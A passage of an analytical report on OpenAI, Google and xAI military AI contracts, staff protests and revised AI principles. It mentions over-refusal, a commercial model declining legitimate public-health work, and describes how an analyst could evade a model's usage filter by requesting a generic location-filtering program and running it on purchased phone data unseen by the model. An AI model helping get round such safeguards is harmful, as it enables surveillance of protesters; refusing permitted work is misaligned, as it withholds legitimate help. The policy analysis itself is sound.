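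- **"Surveillance"** has a technical meaning in FISA, which the clause cites. The lawyer could say that it covers intercepting communications but not analyzing data the government has bought.
- **"Tracking"** and **"monitoring"** suggest following somebody over time. A single search for everyone near a mosque would be neither.
- **"The Department understands"** might be weaker than a plain statement that the limitation prohibits these things.

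The first argument is hard to reconcile with the clause. If analyzing commercial data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the words about commercial data would have no effect, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. The second argument is more plausible because it still gives the clause some effect. As for the third, an official statement of what the Pentagon understood might help OpenAI, since the department would have to explain why it had changed its position. Carson's sympathies are also relevant, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Still, his reading shows how little ambiguity a lawyer would need to argue around the clause.

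The amendment also strengthened the safety stack. Once the contract prohibited some surveillance with purchased data, OpenAI could build a filter against it and justify the filter as enforcing an agreed term. In February, OpenAI would have been refusing a lawful use on its own initiative. This may be the amendment's most valuable effect for a company that depends on technical controls.

The Pentagon's willingness to accept the new wording is harder to explain. Anthropic says the Pentagon had asked it a few days earlier to delete a clause on bulk data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and that Anthropic had "personal vendettas". If the official was right, the department could accept a restriction that went beyond the law when it liked the supplier. Its lawyers may also have considered OpenAI's wording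 easier to comply with than Anthropic's. The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

On March 2, OpenAI announced another limit, saying the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This limit depends on who uses the model rather than the purpose, so it avoids arguments about what counts as surveillance. It is also easier to check, because it depends on whether an agency has an account.

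The two sentences OpenAI published do not contain this exclusion. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that such a restriction would be in the contract rather than a tweet. Carson did not believe the contract contained it, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so at least one senior person at OpenAI thought the company might later drop the exclusion.

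Even a binding exclusion would leave many intelligence analysts with access. Combatant commands have their own intelligence staffs, and OpenAI agreed to send engineers to those commands. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company also had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement. But Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. A limit based on which organization employs the user may have little effect when the organizations work so closely.

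### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's safety stack matters less if the company has agreed to supply a model that hardly ever refuses. The disputed document that The Intercept obtained, labeled "P00003", listed testing and refining "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" among OpenAI's deliverables. The released pages do not describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

There was good reason to think the document was final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for executed contracts only, not drafts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version called P00003. When reporters asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was in the signed contract.

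The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised an explanation but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

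The two denials differ slightly. OpenAI said it had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at OpenAI's request. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained it. The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but that version may not have contained the phrase, since a draft and a final version could have the same label. OpenAI's denial is specific enough to check against the signed version.

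Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. A low refusal rate could also come from correcting mistaken refusals, such as when the commercial version of Claude refused work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model that seldom refuses could still run behind separate filters that block certain requests. OpenAI's post of February 28 ruled out "guardrails off" models but did not promise a particular refusal rate. If the Pentagon got a very compliant model, nearly all the technical protection would have to come from the filters around it.

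### Google's and xAI's classified terms

xAI reached a classified agreement before OpenAI did. A defense official confirmed it to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) on February 23, and the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not comment. Nobody has published the agreement, so outsiders do not know whether it contains any restrictions or lets the government change the safety settings of Grok, xAI's model.

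More is known about Google's terms, mostly because someone described them to The Information, a technology news site. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract on April 27. The deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".

The agreement mentions both of Anthropic's red lines in one clause, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Under the clause, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" them without "appropriate human oversight and control". This is broader than OpenAI's February text in that it mentions target selection and is not confined to "private information".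 But in a contract, "should not" usually expresses a recommendation, while "shall not" creates a duty. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon had no enforceable obligation to follow the clause. The oversight condition is also ambiguous, since it could allow mass surveillance as long as a person oversees it.

Google's contract denies it "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI claims full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). This is the most important difference between the two agreements, because Google gave the government control of the protection that OpenAI mainly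 relies on.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He also thought OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee about domestic surveillance that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

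Google told reporters that it provides "API access" to its commercial models. An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests, but it does not necessarily let the supplier see them. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, guesses in Turner (2026), *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, that for secret work Google installs its models on servers inside an isolated government network, with no connection back to the company. If he is right, Google cannot see how the military uses the model. OpenAI's deployment is "cloud-only", but a classified cloud may be just as isolated. OpenAI says its design lets it verify independently that nobody has crossed its red lines, but it has not explained how.

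OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms it gave OpenAI. Those terms had not become an industry minimum two months later, when Google signed a contract that reportedly gives it less control than OpenAI has. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms, or Google did not insist on them despite protests from its staff.

### An invented example: finding protesters in purchased data

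In a hypothetical case, a military command has bought the location records of ten million US phones from a broker. Each record has a device number, a place and a time, but no name. After a large protest in a Chicago square, an analyst asks a model to list the phones that were there that afternoon and the address where each one is usually located overnight. The addresses would identify many of the people who attended.

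This search might not be lawful. It is still unsettled whether agencies need a warrant for purchased location data, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records they may keep about Americans' political activity. In this example, the command's lawyers approve the search because they suspect a foreign government of helping to organize the protest.

| Terms | Do the words forbid it? | Who decides? | What could stop it at that moment? |
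|---|---|---|---|
| A flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Almost certainly | The Pentagon's staff at first; the developer can object if it finds out | The analyst, a supervisor, or a refusal trained into the model |
| OpenAI's February text | Probably not | The Pentagon's lawyers, by interpreting the laws cited | OpenAI's filters, if it may block a use the Pentagon calls lawful |
| OpenAI's March text | Yes, on an ordinary reading | The Pentagon's lawyers at first; OpenAI has a specific clause to cite against them | OpenAI's filters, which the clause would justify |
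| Bare "any lawful use" | No, unless the law does | The Pentagon's lawyers | The analyst, a supervisor, or a safeguard the developer has left in place |

The flat ban is the most clearly worded. "Mass" is undefined, but few people would deny that it describes a search of ten million phones to identify protesters. If the ban is only contractual, as Anthropic's was for the Pentagon, it can stop such a search only if someone involved knows about the ban and speaks up.

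Under the February text, the command could argue that purchased records are not "private information". If that argument failed, it could cite the suspected foreign involvement as its intelligence purpose and say that a search confined to one square and one afternoon is not "unconstrained". OpenAI's filters might still block the request, but the published clauses appear to allow it.

The March text reverses the likely answer, because the request is deliberate and uses commercially acquired data about identifiable Americans. Carson's imaginary lawyer would reply that a single search is neither tracking nor monitoring. That argument might hold for the list of phones in the square, but it is less convincing for the addresses, since the model has to follow each phone over many nights to find them. The exclusion of intelligence agencies would not apply to this command. If the analyst worked for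 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the exclusion should also have prevented use of the model, provided it is binding.

Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the command could run the search once its lawyers approved it, unless a court or Congress intervened. Google's terms would add that the system should not be used this way without appropriate oversight, but the command could say its lawyers had provided that oversight. If one of Google's filters blocked the search, the government could ask the company to adjust the filter.

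A filter also has to recognize that a request is prohibited. The analyst could ask the model for a short program that selects device numbers by place and time, then run it on the records without showing them to the model. The same program would work for a foreign naval base. OpenAI's March clause might still forbid this use of the model, but only the analyst would know that the program was for Chicago.

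## The case for declining military work, and what staff objections achieved

Some people who build AI models think their employers should not sell the models to armed forces under any contract terms. Others accept the sale but want staff to be free to refuse the work. On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to turn down all classified AI work for the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google signed its classified agreement the same day.

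### Complicity, secrecy and consent

The broadest objection is that anyone who helps an army shares responsibility for what it does. An employee of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, made this argument about the company's military customers in a statement quoted by The Verge Today (2026). The employee said that even if those customers used the technology only for administration, the work was "helping make genocide cheaper, faster, and more efficient".

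Electricity and office software also make an army more efficient, and few objectors want to withhold them. A narrower version of the argument depends on how directly the work contributes to harm and how much the person doing it could know about that harm. It covers an engineer who adapts a model for a combat headquarters, but is harder to apply to a researcher who improves Gemini's general reasoning, because hospitals and armies can both use the result.

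In 2018, Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to "support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons". Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the Pentagon deal, argued in Transformer that the pledge obliged Dean to threaten to leave. A signer could reply that Google's failure to prohibit such weapons is different from supporting them, but that reply is less convincing because the Pentagon has shown interest in building them.

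The employees who wrote to Pichai also made the practical objection that Google cannot monitor what the military does with Gemini on a classified network cut off from the internet. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that "trust us" would therefore be the only safeguard. Turner similarly argues that Google can't apply its stated test for accepting work, that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, without knowing how Gemini will be used.

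This reasoning counts against secret or open-ended work more than against military work in general. Google could still translate maintenance manuals for the Army on servers it runs and monitors. The employees demanded a limit on secrecy, like MIT's rule for its campus. It would be as easy to apply as MIT's rule, because a company knows before it signs whether a contract is classified.

Other objectors say they agreed to work for a different mission. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good"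 and that improvements made in that spirit might now help harm people.

The best reason to take the complaint seriously is that an employee who dislikes a new mission can resign but cannot take back earlier work, which stays in the product. This reason applies less to anyone who joined after February 2025, when Google publicly dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Even Liguori joined after Google had won the Nimbus contract, so her case depends partly on what the company told recruits about its customers.

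A company would give up less by letting individuals refuse military work than by declining the contract, since it could assign the work to someone else. A right to refuse would help engineers assigned to a military project, but it would do little for a researcher who works on Gemini itself, because Google sells the same model to civilians and the Pentagon.

### The case for taking part

Turner reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis defended cooperation with governments as necessary for democratic values to prevail. Years earlier, Hassabis tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that such a board would probably fail under real pressure and that taking part in decisions was more valuable.

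People who leave a company cannot object to its next contract, and if everyone with doubts leaves, no one will. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. But the deal Google signed has no binding limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons, so his presence at the company produced no visible result in the case where objectors most wanted one. Executives also have less reason to give way to a colleague who they believe will stay whatever they decide.

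Some staff favor defense work for moral reasons. An engineer may believe that a democracy under attack deserves the best available tools, or that a better model would help an analyst tell a hospital from a barracks. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan was open to working with the NSA, and few SRI employees wanted restrictions in 1969. A petition shows how many objectors were willing to sign, but not how many colleagues disagree, have no opinion or fear for their jobs.

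Even the objectors disagree about which military work to refuse. Turner, who signed the April letter, thought that refusing all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw but better than no line.

The signers asked Google to decline the work altogether, which Thayer accepts that a company may do. His complaint about private vetoes fits better when staff want the company to take the contract but restrict particular lawful uses. The complaint might then seem stronger against employees than against executives, since employees are unelected and do not run the company.

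### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, and Google won part of the work in September 2017. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* describes Google's part as a small subcontract that its cloud executives hoped would lead to more lucrative defense contracts.

Google engineers known as the "Group of Nine" refused to build a security tool that would have helped the company win military contracts. Current and former employees called that boycott a catalyst for the larger protests, according to Gulf Times' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*.

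In April 2018, employees sent Pichai a one-page letter that opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Neuron Makers' *Weaponization* recounts that they asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by the time the letter became public, and the total later reached about 4,000. Several employees resigned.

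Google's leaders resisted at first, but in June they told staff that the company would not seek to renew the contract. They then published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protesters got most of what they wanted, although Google let the contract run out instead of canceling it.

### The letters of 2026

Staff began objecting to a classified deal for Gemini about two months before Google signed one. Their main collective actions had these results by early December 2026:

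| Action | Support | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to Jeff Dean, late February | About 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff | Use his influence to keep Google within Anthropic's two red lines | Dean backed Anthropic publicly; Google signed the deal |
| Open letter from Google and OpenAI staff, late February | Hundreds of signatures | Refuse, as Anthropic had, to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies accepted a lawful-use standard |
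| Court brief, March 9 | Staff of both companies, including 18 from DeepMind | Rule for Anthropic against the Pentagon | It added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google |
| Letter to Pichai, April 27 | More than 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Google signed the same day |
| Union campaign, from May | 98 percent in a vote of one union's members at DeepMind | End US and Israeli military use, among other demands | Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily; they applied for a ballot |

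Turner was involved in several of these. On February 26, he posted a call in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of organizing through large internal channels, so he noted who had responded and approached them privately about the petition. The petition asked for protection only for Americans, to match Anthropic's terms. He later regretted giving up the demand for wider protection before negotiations began.

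Turner concentrated on Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. He did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but he thought losing a few people it could hardly replace would matter. Dean signed the March brief, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy had organized to tell the court that experts at rival companies shared Anthropic's concerns.

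According to a New York Times report of March 18, which Turner reproduces, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because staff protests had led it to drop a military contract in 2018. The brief reminded them of those protests, and they worried that Google might agree to a deal and then withdraw again. The brief may therefore have slowed the negotiations. It also gave officials a reason to want the clause in which Google gives up any right to veto lawful operations, though they might have demanded it anyway.

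AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the April letter. The signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Management responded in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. It did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and a week later many employees still hadn't heard of it, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

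### Turner's proposed contract framework

In March, Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page alternative that Google could offer the Pentagon, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. He later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. A company adopting it would apply two standards to military, intelligence and police customers:

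- **Force:** A person must exercise "appropriate human control" over each decision to attack a target. A system fails if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them, even if an operator nominally approves each one.
- **Profiling:** The model may not use bulk data to profile people unless investigators already have specific facts about each of them. Data bought from brokers counts, and so does data that an agency collected incidentally.

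Turner wrote these definitions to close gaps in the contracts that companies had signed or proposed. The profiling standard would forbid the search for Chicago protesters in the invented example above. It protects everyone on US soil, so it would cover a foreign student whom OpenAI's clause probably leaves out. The force standard exempts automated defenses against incoming missiles, the use that Michael and Amodei had argued about. It uses the word "appropriate", as the Pentagon's directive does, but Turner specifies what "appropriate" requires and has the company assess whether a system complies.

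Any use to which either standard applied would have to run in a cloud where the company could monitor it and suspend service. On isolated networks, the company would supply only models from which it had removed general abilities to target and profile people. Removing those abilities may be the least practical part of the proposal, because a model that can find patterns in the movements of foreign sailors can probably find them in the movements of protesters, and removing the second ability might well remove the first.

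A review body of seven would check contracts against the standards. The chief scientist would appoint four members from AI research, two from the unit that sells to governments and one independent expert. They would normally have ten business days to review a risky contract but could not block it. Each year, the company would report to all its AI employees how many times the chief executive had overruled the body. Management would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the body's powers.

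The body's main power would therefore be to embarrass management, which may have little effect on executives who "proudly" work with the military. Turner kept the body weak so that executives might accept it. He also included provisions he expected to bargain away, such as a right to take complaints to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Over lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1, Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment. Turner acknowledges that they may have had a legitimate reason he didn't know about. The only detailed account of these exchanges is his.

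He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms. He argues that Google could then have walked away or joined OpenAI and Anthropic in asking for better terms. Google apparently never made the offer, so nobody learned whether a large supplier with a detailed counterproposal would have done better than Anthropic did alone.

### Resignations and the union campaign

Turner left after Google signed. In June, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also resigned, saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). When Turner published his account in July, he knew of no one else who had quit over the deal.

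Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings. Liguori had been on leave since the agreement, and her last day was October 20. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the BBC found others who had left or were preparing to, but did not say how many. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and gives staff channels for raising concerns. It has not announced any change to the agreement.

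Dean and several other senior researchers left in August, when Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind insiders blamed low morale on delayed models, earlier departures and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts". Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's exit with the Pentagon. If Dean did leave over the deal, he left too late to affect its terms.

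Liguori may have won something on a different issue, employees' freedom to criticize the company. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that she told the BBC her colleagues feared retaliation if they spoke out. She also published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from sharing negative opinions of DeepMind for life. The company is now looking to amend such clauses, including in existing contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

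The union campaign began publicly in May, when staff in London asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. The 98 percent vote covered only CWU members at DeepMind, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thought. The members wanted Google to end military use of its AI, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, the CWU said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

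Google rejected the request but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks failed. On November 12, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Their application covered about 1,000 staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that a CWU officer accused management of treating the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. At the start of December, organizers expected a vote soon.

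### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

Maven was a small contract, so Google lost little money by giving it up. The price of Google's 2026 classified agreement is not public, but its agreement with the Pentagon the year before had a $200 million maximum. Money alone doesn't explain Google's choices well, because in 2018 it also abandoned a bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner attributes that decision to the new AI principles. Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so ethics may not have been the deciding factor.

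By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard. Google could tell its staff that it was doing what its rivals did, and those rivals were ready to take any work it refused. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing that standard. In a memo to colleagues, Turner listed reasons Google was vulnerable to similar pressure, including its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it.

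The designation cannot explain why Google first considered the terms. On February 26, the day before Hegseth announced the designation, Turner cited press reports that described Google as "close" to an "all lawful use" deal for classified work. Google had reportedly accepted that standard for unclassified work. The designation could still have made it harder for Google to change its mind.

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. This may explain why many engineers stayed quiet, but it is less convincing for DeepMind, which Steinhorn reports has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. Google may have judged, correctly, that few researchers would leave.

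Organizing had also become harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the project. Fortune (2019) reported that two organizers of a 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, which some 20,000 employees joined, accused the company of retaliating against them. Yet in July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), so staff could still collect as many signatures as in 2018. The military letter may have drawn fewer signatures because employees had less time or information, or because fewer agreed with it.

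The Maven protesters objected to a contract that was due to expire, so Google could satisfy them by letting it lapse. The April letter reached Pichai on the day of the signing, but Turner and others had been objecting since February, so management had time to act on their concerns before then.

Management's view had also changed. Google dropped its public promise on weapons and surveillance more than a year before the deal. It could have done so out of conviction, because of competition or to win government business, so the change is hard to treat as a separate cause.

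OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance within days of its February deal, amid staff dissent, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. The boycott may have mattered more than the staff objections. Google's agreement attracted less public attention, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that this was disappointing.

Two episodes at one company are not enough to show how much each of these differences mattered. Competition and government pressure probably mattered most in 2026, because both made refusal riskier than in 2018. Separating their effects would require a case in which staff objected strongly but either the government made no threat or no rival was willing to do the work. Anthropic's refusal does not help, because its leaders wanted the limits themselves.

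### Faculty votes and employee petitions

Professors at MIT and Stanford could vote on university policy in 1969, whereas Google's staff have no such vote at their company. Stanford's academic senate used this power to end classified research on campus. Many professors also had tenure, which made it hard for the university to dismiss them for objecting. Google employees can petition, organize, leave, or refuse an assignment, as the Group of Nine did, but management has no duty to respond, and those who refuse risk their jobs.

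The professors also knew more about what they were judging than Google's employees did. MIT's review panel included senior people from the laboratories and published its findings before the faculty voted. Turner learned of Google's deal from a group chat, and he says the company never announced it internally. The review body he proposed would have given employees something like MIT's standing committee on the laboratories, which could examine the work and report on it.

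A faculty vote could close the campus to secret research, but the trustees controlled the large laboratories elsewhere. Most of the professors and students who protested did not work in those laboratories, so they could not stop the research by refusing to work. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, build the product that the Pentagon is buying. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close.

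A recognized union would give the London staff a formal role for the first time. DeepMind argues that it would have to negotiate only about matters such as holiday pay and hours, not about which contracts it takes or who works on them. The law appears largely to support this view, because when the state imposes recognition on a British employer, the duty to bargain generally covers pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still need management's consent, or a credible threat to strike, to obtain a right to refuse military work.

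## Whether mission statements and published policies bind their authors

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, and removed that promise in February 2025. The union campaigners at Google DeepMind want Google to restore it. OpenAI and Meta relaxed their published limits in 2024. Militaries then expanded their use of all three companies' models, but that sequence alone does not show that the companies changed their rules to win defense work.

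### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but did not mention the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

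OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". His explanation is better evidence that defense work influenced the rewrite than the timing is, but it does not show that OpenAI already had classified networks in mind. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was pitching its products to the military by October 2024. OpenAI signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon the following June.

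The ban may have been weak even before OpenAI deleted it. In 2023, the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some custom chatbots on its platform suggested that military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations that did not directly involve developing weapons.

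### Meta's exception for US and allied defense agencies

Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, but made an exception for the United States and some of its allies. Llama's acceptable-use policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In November 2024, Meta let more than a dozen US agencies and contractors use Llama for defense work, according to NDTV. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, Deccan Herald reported. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that these uses would support American security and help establish "US open-source standards in the global race for AI leadership", as quoted by Mobile World Live.

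Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. But Meta wrote the policy and could grant exceptions to it. After the decision, outsiders could no longer tell from the policy alone which military uses Meta allowed.

The exception also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 Meta extended it to NATO and more allies in Europe and Asia. Meta still applied the ban to China's armed forces. Shortly before the November 2024 announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama for intelligence analysis and command decisions. Meta said this violated its terms but also called the use of a "single, and outdated" version irrelevant, according to GZERO Media. The Reuters report may have affected when Meta announced the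 exception, but it is less likely to have caused the exception itself. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta had already lined up partners including Accenture, Deloitte, Microsoft and Oracle, and such arrangements usually take more than a few days.

The armed forces could download Llama for free, so they did not need a contract with Meta to use it. Meta was not among the companies in the Pentagon's July 2025 or May 2026 announcements.

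### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google wrote its AI principles under pressure from the staff protests over Project Maven, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research" and business decisions. It listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

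- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything intended for a use that would breach human rights or well-established international law

Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. It also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so it did not promise to keep the list permanently.

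Google removed its list of promises on February 4, 2025. The replacement, *Responsible AI*, set out three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The company said it would stay consistent with international law and human rights and would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition to develop it. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to a blog post that did not mention them, according to Fortune (2025).

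Google's prototype agreement with the Pentagon came five months later. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents to the department's three million personnel for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. But Google had sold AI services to Israel's military while the old list was in force, so the list had never kept the company out of defense work.

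The old wording might not have blocked the classified agreement of April 2026 either. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that it was selling a general tool. A targeting system built for the Pentagon would have been much harder to reconcile with the pledge. Removing the pledge therefore mattered most for custom work and for employees who wanted a specific promise to cite against management.

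### The claim that Google's principles have not changed

Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post that announced the new principles. He told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). Two months later he went further, telling Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). He said the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

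The 2018 document did contain that requirement, in almost the same words. But Google had listed weapons and surveillance separately, as things it would not build however large the benefits. Turner argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that "a principle is something you commit to in advance", so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. He wrote in Transformer that Hassabis could not both announce the changes and claim that nothing had changed. Hassabis may have been right about his own values, but he was wrong about the published rules, which Google (2026) described in its own responsibility report as principles "we updated last year".

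He also said Google had revised them because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. Capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now available to everyone, he said, and Google had a duty to help where it was the best in the world, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. At a DeepMind meeting in January 2026, he again defended helping democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity, TechSpot reported.

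Greater danger is a serious reason to reconsider a ban on weapons, because a democracy facing invasion may need them. But Hassabis's examples do not support removing Google's ban. The 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with the military on cybersecurity, and defending people against a biological attack would hardly have counted as building a weapon. He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although other countries were building them.

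The availability of other models only partly supports Hassabis's position. If any army can download a capable model, Google prevents less harm by refusing to sell its own, but a democracy also has less need of Google in particular. Hassabis answered that Google would concentrate its custom work on areas it was uniquely suited to. The agreement Google signed that July was much broader, covering prototypes to "improve military advantage" across the armed forces, according to contract documents obtained by The Intercept.

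Human Rights Watch (2025) expected the change to lead to "a race to the bottom", but Turner reports that Google has since stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. A company can evidently turn down work without a published ban, but outsiders cannot predict such decisions or hold the company to them.

### How much a broad mission rules out

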